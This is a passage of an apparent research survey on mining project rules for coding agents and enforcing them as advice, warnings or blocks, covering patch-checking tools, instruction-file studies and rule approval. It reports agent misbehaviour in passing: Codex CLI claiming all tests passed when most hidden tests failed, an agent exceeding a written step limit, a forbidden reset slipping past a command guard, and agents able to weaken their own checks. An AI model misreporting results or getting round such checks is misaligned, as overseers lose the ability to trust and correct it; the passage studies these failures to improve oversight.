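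One of their cases comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The program converted a name into a number and used it as an array index without checking that it was small enough. The official patch added the missing check. An incorrect patch also reversed the test for whether the conversion had succeeded, so the program rejected every valid name. It no longer crashed, and it passed the project's tests because none of them tried a valid name there. The old program creates a file when given a valid name and the patched one doesn't, so comparing the two on one valid name exposes the mistake.

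Sarker and Lahiri tested the method on 385 patches that stopped the reported crash. Of these, 251 were wrong patches that the researchers made by introducing small errors into official ones. The other 134 were official patches or equivalent to them. DeepDiff runs both programs on inputs that a language model generated and compares the values that the changed function writes. In another mode, the model only reads the code and describes inputs on which the programs should behave differently.

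| What counts as evidence against a patch | Wrong patches found | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A new crash or a failed build | 6% | Not reported |
| Any difference from the old program when run | 64% | 18% |
| A difference when run, plus a described visible effect | 62% | 13% |
| At least one described difference, without running the code | 79% | 19% |
| At least 12 described differences, without running the code | 16% | 0% |

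Comparing behaviour is much better than waiting for a crash. However, nearly two thirds of the patches in this experiment were wrong, so false alarms look less important here than they would be in practice. If only 100 of 1,000 patches were wrong, the method in the second row would flag 64 of those 100 and also 162 correct patches, a precision of 28%.

Flaws in the comparison, such as confusion over renamed variables, explained only 29% of the false alarms. Many of the others were probably intended changes. In one OpenSC patch, the developers fixed a crash that happened when a function returned zero. The same edit also made the program stop with an error when the function returned a negative number, instead of continuing as before. DeepDiff flags this second change even though the developers intended it.

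Sarker and Lahiri also had a language model judge whether each difference was intentional, based on the code, the patch and the input. None of their filters removed the false alarms without also missing some wrong patches, and they suggest using evidence about the developer's intentions as a next step. An agent adding a feature needs such evidence because the old program can't show what the new feature should do.

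### Inferring what the change is for

Developers usually describe a change when they propose it, and a language model can turn the description into a check. Le-Cong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *PatchGuru*, do this for pull requests in four steps:

1. PatchGuru collects the title, description, commit messages, discussion and linked issues, and a model discards whatever is irrelevant.
2. The model writes a *comparison program* that contains the old and new versions of the changed function, some test inputs, and a list of assertions. Each assertion covers behaviour that should stay the same, behaviour that should change in a stated way, or behaviour that is new.
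3. PatchGuru runs the program. If every assertion holds, the model makes the assertions more general and tries unusual inputs.
4. If an assertion fails, the model reviews the failure and decides whether the code or the assertion is at fault. PatchGuru reports only the failures it blames on the code.

For the withdrawal fee, one assertion would be that both versions leave the balance unchanged when they refuse a request. Another would be that after a successful withdrawal, the new version leaves 2 less in the account than the old one. The third step might then test a withdrawal of the entire balance, where a fee of 2 would overdraw the account.

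A bug in Marshmallow, a Python library that checks and converts data, shows why the third step is useful. The library's validator rejected `file://` addresses without a host name, and a pull request was meant to fix this. PatchGuru's first assertions passed, but it then tried an address beginning with `FILE://` in capitals, which the new code still rejected. Comparing the two versions would not have exposed this bug, because both reject the address.

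The researchers ran PatchGuru on 400 pull requests, 100 each from the Python projects Marshmallow, Keras, pandas and SciPy. It produced working assertions for 336 and issued 39 warnings, of which 24 (62%) were correct. Twelve of the warnings identified previously unknown bugs still in the code. Developers confirmed all 12 and had fixed 11 by the time of the paper. All 400 pull requests had already passed the projects' own review, so PatchGuru might be right more often on an agent's unreviewed work, which probably contains more bugs.

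An earlier tool, Testora, finds differences between the two versions and then has a model decide whether each was intended. On the same 400 pull requests, it issued 22 warnings, of which 7 were correct. Testora found 5 bugs that PatchGuru missed, so PatchGuru found 24 of the 29 bugs that either tool detected. The total number of bugs in the pull requests is unknown, and any that both tools missed would lower PatchGuru's recall further.

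Eight of PatchGuru's 15 false alarms came from unrealistic test inputs. Only 3 came from incorrect assertions, and in some of these the model had correctly identified the developers' intention but wrote an assertion that contradicted it. For example, one pull request changed how pandas displays an empty frozen set, and the model's assertion required the notation that the developers had decided against.

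The final review matters most for precision. Without it, PatchGuru would have issued 195 warnings, and the researchers estimate that only 13% would have been correct. They also estimate that the review discarded one real bug. The number may be higher, because 1 of the 20 discarded warnings they inspected was real, and at that rate the 156 discarded warnings would include about eight real bugs.

PatchGuru handles only changes to a single function, and it does not start from mined rules. But assertions like these could help sort violations of mined rules by suspending a rule where the description contradicts it and keeping it in force everywhere else. In the invented example, suppose such a filter recognised 45 of the 50 intended changes and wrongly dismissed 2 of the 16 breaches. That would leave 38 alerts, 14 of them real (37%). If the project also removed its false rules, 14 of 19 alerts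 would be real (74%), a much higher share than either improvement would achieve alone.

*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026) presents ORION, which similarly combines the stated intention with the code's structure to separate preserved from changed behaviour. ORION determines what should hold before writing any tests, which makes its reasoning easier to inspect.

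### When the description is wrong

Le-Cong and colleagues count a PatchGuru warning as correct whenever the code does not match its stated intention. In seven of the 24 correct warnings, they judged the code's behaviour to be desirable, so the fault was in the description. For example, one pandas pull request described a new way of selecting data but did not mention that it worked only on series indexed by integers. Counting only bugs in the code lowers precision from 62% (24 of 39 warnings) to 44% (17 of 39). An agent instructed to make the code match its description would have changed working code in those seven cases.

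A task description can also be too broad. "Clean up the withdrawal code" could seem to permit almost any change, including removing the check that refuses overdrafts. A sensible default is that a rule stays in force unless the task clearly contradicts it. Adding a fee contradicts the rule about exact subtraction, but not the rule that a refused request leaves the balance unchanged. The task also doesn't determine what should happen when the fee would overdraw the account, so whoever set the task should decide.

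The hardest case is a clear but mistaken task. Suppose a user asks an agent to make Jinja's `first` filter raise an error on an empty sequence, unaware that Jinja's element-selecting filters all return "undefined" in that case. The agent would break the rule on purpose, and any method that relies on the task description would classify this as an intended change. The agent can't be sure the task is mistaken, since the maintainers may have decided to change the convention, so it would do better to point out the conflict before it starts work.

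Coding agents often write the descriptions of their own pull requests. An agent that added a fee by mistake might list it as a feature, and a check that relied on the description would accept the fee. The original task is better evidence of intent because it was written before the code.

### Tests written for a single change

Meta has tried inferring intentions on a much larger codebase. Its method comes from a distinction in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) between two kinds of test. A *hardening* test passes when written and stays in the codebase to guard against later mistakes. A *catching* test is supposed to fail on a proposed change, which shows that the change has broken something. A mined rule that a project keeps as a check does the same job as a hardening test. Both are limited because whoever writes them can't know which future changes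 will be intentional.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company generates catching tests. A language model infers the purpose of a change from its title, summary and code, and lists ways an attempt to achieve it could go wrong. For each risk, it builds a faulty version of the old program and writes tests that pass on the old program but fail on the faulty one. The system then runs the tests on the real change, and a failure shows that some behaviour has changed. The table compares this method with two simpler ones.

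| How the model wrote the tests | Tests | Share that failed on the change | Changes with at least one such test |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the old program alone | 4,499 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| By treating the change as a bug | 1,621 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| From the inferred purpose and its risks | 811 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

A failing test doesn't show whether the difference in behaviour was intended, so Meta also built filters for false alarms. One filter looks for recurring patterns. It treats a difference as suspicious if the code change's stated purpose was to reorganise code, remove unused code or only add something such as logging, because none of these should alter existing behaviour. It treats a difference as probably harmless if the test merely expected a function to be called a certain number of times. Together with a panel of language models, the filters reduced human review by about 70%.

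While they were still developing the filters, the engineers picked 41 promising cases and asked the developers who had made the changes about them. Eight were real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. That is a precision of 19.5%, about the same as in the invented example, even though these cases were hand-picked and the tests were specific to each change.

Meta (2026) emphasises that these tests never join the codebase, so nobody has to maintain them and they can't become outdated. But the model has to identify the risks afresh each time, and it might miss something easy to overlook, such as Tiktoken's repair step. Mined rules could supply such risks, and a wrong rule would do less harm as a suggestion for a test than as a permanent check.

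### What it costs to ask

Sometimes only a person can decide whether a change was intended, and how long that takes depends heavily on the question. Becker and colleagues found that engineers answered much faster when asked about behaviour than when shown a test to debug. For example, an engineer might be told that an expression used to be true and is now false, and asked whether that is expected. The author of a change can usually answer in seconds, and dismissing an alarm never took more than a few minutes. A question about whether some elements of a large data structure should have changed order could take far longer. Becker and colleagues therefore think a project can tolerate about ten times as many false alarms for the simple kind of question.

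At three minutes each, the 85 alerts in the invented example would take a little over four hours to answer, or about 16 minutes for each real breach found. Many projects would consider that worthwhile for serious bugs but not for missing changelog entries. Meta's 41 questions in about six weeks are very few for a company of its size, so its experience may not carry over to a project that asks as often as the one in the example. People may pay less attention by the eightieth question.

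Meta's engineers also received the questions just after submitting their changes, when they remembered the changes best. Someone supervising a coding agent may never have read the code. Becker and colleagues argue that a surprising answer is particularly valuable in that situation because it helps the person understand what the agent wrote.

### Tying a rule to its code

A project can avoid some of these questions by noticing when a rule needs rechecking before an agent relies on it. *Executable Code Knowledge* (Gao, 2026) attaches rules to the functions they describe. In one example, a pricing function is labeled with the rule that VIP users get 10% off orders above 100 and the command that tests it. The system computes a fingerprint for the function, the rule, its conditions and its evidence. Each fingerprint is a short code that changes whenever the underlying text does. If any fingerprint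 has changed since the test last passed, the system marks the rule as stale.

Gao tried this on 17 functions in three small Python libraries, editing the code, the rule or the test command in turn. The system detected all 50 of these edits and correctly ignored 17 edits made elsewhere in the same files. A plain rules file has no means of detecting edits, so it detected none. A fingerprint is designed to change with the text, so the perfect score shows little more than that the software works. Gao did not test it on the edits developers make in their ordinary work.

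Such a system will mark a rule as stale even when somebody only renames a variable and the rule is still true. It will also miss a change in behaviour that comes from another function, because the fingerprint covers only the text of the labelled one, so a rule that isn't marked may be false. It would still help with the withdrawal fee, because the edit would mark the exact-subtraction rule as stale, and an agent that saw the mark would know to compare the rule with its task before obeying it.

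The hand-written labels in this study covered code touched by only 11 of the 26 test changes. A miner could draft more, but many project norms have no single function to attach to. Jinja's changelog rule, for instance, applies to the whole project, and the evidence for it is a contribution guide.

### Rules that outlast their purpose

Rules can also go out of date without anybody breaking them, for example when a project decides to replace one function with another but leaves the migration half finished. RepoNorm can search a project's Git history for signs that a norm has been replaced, but few tools remove a rule once it is in an instruction file.

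*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) followed one set of rules for six weeks in a private repository of text documents and small scripts for a job search, language study and household administration. Three agent tools edited the repository daily. Whenever an agent made a mistake that could happen again, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded it and its fix. The final list has 118 failures.

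The largest class, with 48 failures (41%), was stale documentation, meaning statements that had been true until something else in the repository changed. That share depends on how thoroughly people searched, since 35 of the 48 came from a single day of audits. Without that day, stale documentation would be 13 of 83 failures. But each time a new automatic check stopped one form of it, such as outdated file counts, another form appeared within nine days.

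Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also measured how well language models find stale statements, using 47 known examples. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 50% of them on average, and at least 93% of what it reported was correct. Three audits together found 64%. Nine audits by three models found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current file, but only 2 of the 5 that could be recognised from the Git history alone. This suggests that audits could miss superseded mined rules, which may contradict nothing except an old commit. The test was also fairly easy, since an earlier audit by a language model had already found 22 of the 47.

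In the last part of the study, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures to see whether their fixes were still needed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task three times with the fix and three times without it, and completed four of the five tasks. In three of those four, the failure never occurred, even without the fix. In the fourth, the model failed to update counts in the documentation in all three runs without the automatic check, but the check prevented this failure in both completed runs that had it.

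The "three out of four" result is weaker evidence for deleting rules than it seems. One of the three fixes was a check for a forbidden punctuation mark, but both conditions kept a written ban on the mark. Another blocked a destructive command that the agent never tried to use. Only one task removed a written rule and then tested the agent in the situation the rule was for. The agent made no mistakes in three runs, but an agent that failed 60% of the time would still complete three runs without a mistake about once in 16 tries.

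Meanwhile, instruction files keep growing. The main rule file in this repository went from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. A length limit then brought it down to 1,435, but many of the rules had moved to other files. Across all the files, the rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A round of manual pruning cut them by 32%, but they grew by 27% in the three weeks before the study ended. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites larger studies with similar results. Chakrabarti studied 1,867 repositories and found that instruction files grow by 226% on average, and that the longer an instruction has been there, the less likely anyone is to remove it. Cai and colleagues surveyed 99 practitioners, and 78% said they had changed their rules to correct an AI's mistakes, most often by adding a prohibition.

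Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and repeating the original task without the rule after each model upgrade. If the agent no longer fails, the rule can be removed. This is a good test for rules that correct an agent's habits, but a mined rule usually describes what the project needs. Jinja will still require a changelog entry even when every agent writes one unprompted. Maintainers could then remove the instruction from the agent's file to save space, but they should keep any automatic check until they drop the requirement.

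Detecting rare mistakes takes many more than three repetitions. If an agent breaks a rule in one run out of 20, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. The 30 main runs in this study cost about $3.55, so 59 similar runs would cost about $7 per rule, though runs in a large codebase would cost more.

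## Advice, warnings and blocks: using mined rules on agents

A team that has mined rules from its project must decide how strictly to enforce them. It can give the agent a rule as *advice*, which the agent reads but may ignore. It can build a check that raises a *warning*, so that the agent has to change its code or explain why the rule doesn't apply. Or it can make the check a *block*, which keeps the change out of the project until the code passes or somebody removes the rule.

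How much harm a wrong rule does depends heavily on whether it is used as advice, a warning or a block. Suppose a project adopts Daikon's false rule that a deposit must be at least 35, and an agent then writes a correct feature that accepts a deposit of 20.

| Use of the rule | What this wrong rule does to the correct feature | What a right rule does to a faulty change |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The agent may add a needless minimum of 35, or may ignore the rule | The agent may avoid the fault, but nothing stops it |
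| Warning | Somebody spends time explaining why the rule doesn't apply | Somebody learns of the fault, but may dismiss it |
| Block | The feature stays out until somebody removes the rule | The fault stays out until the agent fixes it |

The value of a block depends on its precision over violations, *p*. For each faulty change that it stops, it also stops an average of

(1 − p) ÷ p

correct ones. At 19%, the precision in the invented example of 1,000 changes, that is about 4.3. At 2%, which is what Legunsen and colleagues found for mined rules about Java's libraries, it is 49. A bank might accept four needless stops to prevent one lost payment, but few projects would accept 49 to prevent a stream from being closed in the wrong way. An agent may also respond to a wrong block by rewriting correct code until it passes, which is worse than a delay.

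### How many wrong rules reach the agent

By default, RepoNorm produced 1,990 entries in 14 packages, or about 142 per package. At 86% precision, about 20 of those 142 are wrong in at least one field. An agent needs only the entries that apply to its change. If ten apply and their errors are independent,

chance that at least one is wrong = 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 78%

The chance is 94% for the larger collection, which has a precision of 75.17%. A miner would need a precision of about 99.5% to bring the chance down to 5%.

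Errors are probably not independent, because a model that misreads one guide may draw several wrong norms from it. The average would still be 1.4 wrong entries out of ten, but the errors would be concentrated in fewer changes. Many would also be minor, because He and colleagues count errors strictly.

A wrong rule does harm only when it changes what the agent does. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gives an unplanned example. The study tested four coding agents on twenty small repositories and checked their work with hidden tests. Its rules file required agents to add idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and also to do exactly what the task asked. On these tasks the two rules conflicted. Three agents followed the task, and excluding the fourth, pass rates with and without the file differed by only 1.3 points. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex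 CLI, passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that all tests passed when it had failed more than half of the hidden ones.

Either rule would have been reasonable in a different file. Precision is measured one entry at a time, so both rules could count as correct despite their conflict. The same file was nearly harmless to three agents and very harmful to one, so a project that changes its agent can't assume its rules will still have the same effect.

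### What instruction files do for agents

Most rules reach agents as advice. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study by Galster and colleagues in which fewer than 20% of projects used anything more advanced than instruction files.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help agents complete tasks. They ran four pairings of agent and model on 438 tasks. SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues from well-known Python projects, supplied 300 tasks from projects that had no instruction files. The other 138 came from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written one. The agents attempted every task both without a file and with one that a model generated from the repository through the agent's recommended setup command. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own file.

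Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the 300 tasks (p = 0.87) and by 2 points on the 138 (p = 0.37), while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). All three changes could be due to chance. The developers' files did better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038), but that difference would not be significant after correcting for the four comparisons. The model-written files increased the cost per task by 20% on the first set of tasks and 23% on the second, and the developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

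The agents did act on the files. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files. But the codebase overviews in most of the generated files did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written files for now, and limiting hand-written ones to requirements that the README doesn't already cover. A list of mined norms is closer to such requirements than to an overview, so the poor result for generated files may not apply to it.

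*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks. The agents failed because they lacked implementation skill, not knowledge of the repository.

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, a drop of 29%, and the median number of tokens the model wrote fell by 17%. The median total number of tokens, including those the model read, hardly changed. The researchers checked 50 of the results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but they did not test whether the code was correct, so they can't rule out that the faster runs produced worse code.

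### Random rules and prohibitions

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, different rule files on 58 tasks that it had solved in one or two of three earlier attempts.

| Rule file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Rules chosen by the researchers | 63.8% |
| Three random files from GitHub | 63.8% |
| Popular files | 60.3% |
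| Rules for a different kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Rules for the same kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Popular files with the sentences shuffled | 56.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that having rules matters far more than what the rules contain, perhaps because any set of instructions makes the model work more carefully. No single rule file differed significantly from having no rules. Their main evidence is that all seven files they tried (the table leaves out one) beat the baseline, which they calculate had a 0.8% probability of happening by chance. But this calculation treats the seven comparisons as independent, when all of them use the same baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, every file would look helpful. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the agent solved an average of 60.3% with no rules over three runs. Compared with that average, only two of the seven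 files did better, one did the same, and four did worse.

They also started with 18 chosen rules and removed one at a time, on 35 tasks. Removing any of three rules lowered the success rate by more than five points, and all three were prohibitions: don't refactor unrelated code, don't install new dependencies and don't modify unrelated files. Removing any of four others raised it by more than five points, and all four told the agent to do something, such as follow the code style or handle edge cases. The other 11 made little difference. But on 35 tasks, a change of more than five points can be as few as two tasks, and the pattern is no longer significant with a threshold of ten points. The pattern is a reasonable hint about how to word a rule, but it is weak evidence for discarding every positive instruction.

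These rules also differ from those a miner would find. The researchers collected 25,532 rules from GitHub, but nearly 65% were specific to one project, and they excluded those from their experiments because they would not transfer to other projects. Jinja's changelog rule is one of this kind. One of the prohibitions the researchers tested was "Do not add type stubs, documentation, or formatting changes unless requested", which had little effect on their tasks. In Jinja, an agent following this rule would skip documentation that the contribution guide requires.

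### Why these results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Gloaguen's and Zhang's teams score a patch by running tests. An agent that follows a rule about changelogs uses extra tokens without improving its score, so in these studies the rule looks like pure overhead. When He and colleagues also measured compliance, RepoNorm clearly improved compliance with contribution norms, but its effect on passing tests could have been chance. Advice can therefore help maintainers without raising an agent's benchmark score.

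The files also differed in content. Gloaguen's generated files mostly described the repository. Lulla's team selected developers' files that covered conventions, structure and the project's purpose, and Zhang's rules were general programming advice. None of these studies tested a list of checked, project-specific rules.

The conflicting results on speed and cost are harder to explain. Codex was faster with an instruction file in Lulla's study, but in Gloaguen's it took slightly more steps and cost more with the developers' files. Lulla's team used only pull requests of up to 100 changed lines, and on such small tasks a file that answers one question early could make the run much shorter. But neither team tested this explanation, and both ran each task only once per condition. All of these studies used models that are now several generations old.

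### When agents know the rules and break them

A more relevant test for mined rules is whether agents follow a project's requirements once they have them. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) built the SWE-CC benchmark from the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects. A language model extracted 1,759 rules, and the researchers kept the 823 that were mandatory and that a program could check. The model then wrote a checker for each. Two people reviewed 150 checkers and accepted 87.2%. The researchers classified 64% of the checkers as only approximating their rule, so some of the violations below are probably not real.

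The rules rarely carry over from one project to another. Only 12 of the 823 rules had a close counterpart in another project, and projects can even have opposite rules. Django requires an issue number in commit messages, for example, and Flask forbids one. A file of popular rules from GitHub could therefore supply almost none of them.

The researchers ran two agents with four models on 500 tasks and asked for a complete pull request with commits and a description. In one condition, the agent received the web addresses of the contributor documents and an instruction to read them. In the other, it received a local file listing the rules.

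| | Told where the documents are | Given the rules in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent tried to get the rules | 28.9% | 91.6% opened the file |
| Applicable rules followed, mini-SWE-agent | 55.7% | 64.4% |
| Applicable rules followed, OpenHands | 58.2% | 67.0% |
| Tasks solved, mini-SWE-agent | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| Tasks solved, OpenHands | 83.9% | 83.1% |

The SWE-CC results suggest that telling an agent to read the contribution guide is a poor substitute for giving it a list of rules. RepoNorm's evaluation did not test this alternative. In 71% of SWE-CC runs the agent never tried to open the documents, and more than half of the attempts retrieved no rules. Part of the problem is access, which a project could avoid by keeping the guide in its repository.

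In the second condition, the agents received the rules that the checkers would test, as if a perfect miner had supplied them. They still broke about a third of the applicable rules. Compliance with rules about commits rose from 60% to 87% for mini-SWE-agent, so a reminder is enough for some rules. For rules about AI-assisted contributions, which include disclosing the use of AI, it rose from 15% to only 27%. Better mining would not fix this, because the agents already had the right rules.

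A check that examines only the finished patch can't detect violations in how the agent worked, such as failing to run the tests before committing. These made up 50.3% of the violations in runs that solved the task.

### Turning written rules into checks

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a tool that compiles an instruction file into checks that run while the agent works:

1. ContextCov splits the file along its headings. If "Use pytest" appears under "Backend" and then "Testing", a language model rewrites it as a rule about backend tests, so that the rule keeps its scope.
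2. A model sorts each rule into one of four kinds: rules about commands, about patterns in the code, about how modules may depend on each other, and about design principles that take judgment to apply.
3. For the first three kinds, a coding agent writes a short Python check, tries it on samples and revises it if it seems to raise false alarms. For design principles, it writes guidelines for a model that will act as judge.
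4. To check commands, ContextCov puts a small wrapper program in front of tools such as `npm`, so that the wrapper sees each command before it runs. The other checks examine the code and the links between its files. When a check fails, the agent receives the rule and the place where it broke it.

The project instructions for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's editor, forbid the command `npm run compile`. ContextCov blocks the command because a program can recognise it with certainty. The instructions also forbid one component from using another's storage keys, the names under which it saves its data. ContextCov only warns about this, because a simple search can't establish which component a key belongs to, and the language model it uses instead may be wrong.

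The tool is much stricter when the wording of a rule is unclear. It interprets "Use pnpm" as a ban on three other package managers everywhere in the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. Sharma argues that a wrong block then prompts the developer to write the rule more precisely. That is reasonable when a maintainer wrote the rule and can clarify it. When a mined rule is vague, the cause may be a wrong inference from the evidence, and strict enforcement would turn that uncertain inference into a ban, so an unclear mined rule should start as advice or a warning.

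### What enforcement achieved

Sharma compared ContextCov with two baselines on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using an agent running GPT-5.2. One baseline gave the agent only the instruction file, and the other added a second model that reviewed each patch. Both the reviewing model and ContextCov could send the agent back up to five times.

| What the agent received | Final patches with no violation | Tasks solved |
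|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| File and a reviewing model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| File and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The rules in this experiment were requirements that people had already stated or configured, not ones inferred from behaviour. The 12 projects had no instruction files from the period of the tasks, so a language model wrote the files, using only rules it could find in contributor guides, settings and automated workflows. The 88.3% therefore shows how well an agent meets known rules under enforcement, but does not measure whether a miner would have found the right ones.

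ContextCov used the same checks to guide the agent and to score it. The agent could keep revising until it passed them, which partly guarantees a high score. To test the checks, Sharma ran them on the projects' existing code, where they reported 5,435 violations. People judged a sample of 384 and found that 82.8% were correct. By the formula above, a block with that precision would stop about one correct change for every five faulty ones. If the sample is representative, the projects' own code contains about 4,500 real violations. It is therefore unclear how many of these rules the maintainers care enough about to enforce.

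The rise in solved tasks is encouraging because it suggests that strict checks don't hinder the agent. But the rise is only just significant (p = 0.031, before correcting for the three comparisons), and the agent with the file alone had no extra rounds to fix its work. Extra rounds can't be the whole explanation, since runs with the reviewing model were allowed the same number and showed no gain. Runs with ContextCov took 29% longer on average than runs with the file alone.

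With mined rules, a false alarm could come from a wrong rule or from a faulty translation of a correct one, so a project that joined two tools like RepoNorm and ContextCov should expect more false alarms than ContextCov had. Multiplying RepoNorm's 86% by ContextCov's 82.8% wouldn't give a sound estimate of the combined precision, because the first is a percentage of rules and the second is a percentage of violations.

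Other work also finds that limits in software hold better than limits in a prompt. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares two similar agents with limits on how many steps they could take. One had its limit built into the surrounding program and stayed within it. The other had only a written limit of 30 steps and took 67 in one phase.

Blocks can, however, stop harmless commands and miss forbidden ones. In the repository that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi studied, a guard searched each command for dangerous text. It stopped all four attempts to overwrite shared history and 13 of 19 recursive deletions. But it also blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command, and it missed a forbidden reset when the agent put an extra option in the middle of the command. The errors came from the check, since the rule against destructive resets was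 right in every case.

### Existing tests as the guardrail

A project may already have tests that its agents don't use as guardrails. These tests check requirements that somebody chose, so no mining is needed to find them. In a large project, running every test can take too long, and it is hard to know which ones a change might break.

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, built a tool that links tests to code. It reads a Python project and records which functions call each other, which files import each other and which tests seem to cover which code. It then scores each test for a proposed change:

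score = 0.7 × weight for the type of link + 0.3 × confidence in the link

A test that directly exercises the changed code scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.965. One that only imports the changed file scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.485. The agent receives the links in a text file, along with a short instruction to look up the relevant tests, run them and fix any failures. This is closer to advice than to a block, since nothing forces the agent to run the tests.

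The researchers tried it on 100 tasks with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model running on consumer hardware. They counted tests that had passed before the change and failed after it.

| Guidance | Previously passing tests that failed | Patches that broke at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) | 26 of 86 (30%) |
| "Write tests first" instructions | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) | 25 of 75 (33%) |
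| The same, with the list of relevant tests | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) | 25 of 74 (34%) |

The number of broken tests fell by 72%, but the share of patches that broke something did not fall. Two tasks in the astronomy library Astropy account for 390 of the 407 failures avoided. On one, the agent broke 322 tests without the list and 12 with it. On the other, it broke 80 without the list and produced no patch with it. The list may well prevent failures this large, but the experiment had too few of them to be sure. The poor result for the instructions alone also depends on a few tasks, three of which caused 603 of the 799 failures.

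The list still seems a sensible first step for any project, because running relevant tests takes little effort and the tests have already proved useful to somebody. It can't protect anything that no test covers. The Jinja and Tiktoken patches passed every functional check, so using those checks more carefully would have made no difference.

### Who approves the rules

Someone has to decide which mined rules become advice, warnings or blocks, and who may change them later. An agent that can edit its own checks can weaken them, so a person, or at least a separate process, should approve those edits.

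Existing tools give developers some control over the rules. RepoNorm gives agents read-only files and leaves undecided candidate rules to developers. ContextCov stores its checks in a file that developers can read, edit or switch off. It also encourages agents to propose corrections to badly scoped rules, which is useful as long as the proposals need approval. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi let agents add log entries freely but required explicit approval for any edit to a rule or check.

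Reviewers can get used to approving requests without checking them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a report from Anthropic that users approve 93% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but a reviewer who is used to agreeing could easily miss a harmful one. Alerts caused by intended changes add to the problem, because each may lead to a request to change a rule that was correct before the change.

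Reviewing mined rules also takes time. Nobody has measured how long a maintainer needs to review one of RepoNorm's entries, but Amazon's experts took about five minutes to decide whether a group of similar code changes justified a rule. At that rate, a package of 142 entries would take about 12 hours, and a package of about 448 entries, from the larger collection, would take about 37. A maintainer who knew what to write could finish the median set of hand-written instructions, which has 818 words, in an afternoon. Mining mainly saves the maintainer from having to think of every rule in advance, which is harder than typing the rules and is where hand-written files are most likely to fall short.

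A full review could make a good list worse, because people misjudge mined rules, as Staats and colleagues found with Daikon's conditions. If a maintainer wrongly rejected 20% of RepoNorm's correct entries and accepted 40% of the incorrect ones, the review would raise precision from 86% to 92% but remove about 24 correct entries along with 12 incorrect ones. RepoNorm's entries are in plain language and link to their evidence, so people would probably judge them more accurately than Daikon's formulas. Even so, the 12 hours of review would be hard to justify for advice, where a wrong entry often does no harm.

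It makes more sense for a maintainer to review only the rules the project wants to enforce. The rest could go to agents as advice, labelled as unreviewed. Reviewing ten rules at five minutes each would take less than an hour. Good candidates for enforcement are rules that a document explicitly requires and a program can check exactly, such as Jinja's rule about adding a changelog entry. A rule based only on a pattern in the code, such as the one about empty sequences in Jinja's filters, could start as a warning, and the project could make it a block if it raises few false alarms.

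Maintainers have to repeat the review as the project changes. RepoNorm can rebuild a package in about nine minutes, but a maintainer can't recheck the result nearly as fast. ContextCov reduces the equivalent work by keeping the checks for any section of the instruction file that hasn't changed. Maintainers could keep their approvals in the same way, but they would also need to detect changes to the code behind each rule, since a mined rule can become false while its wording stays the same.
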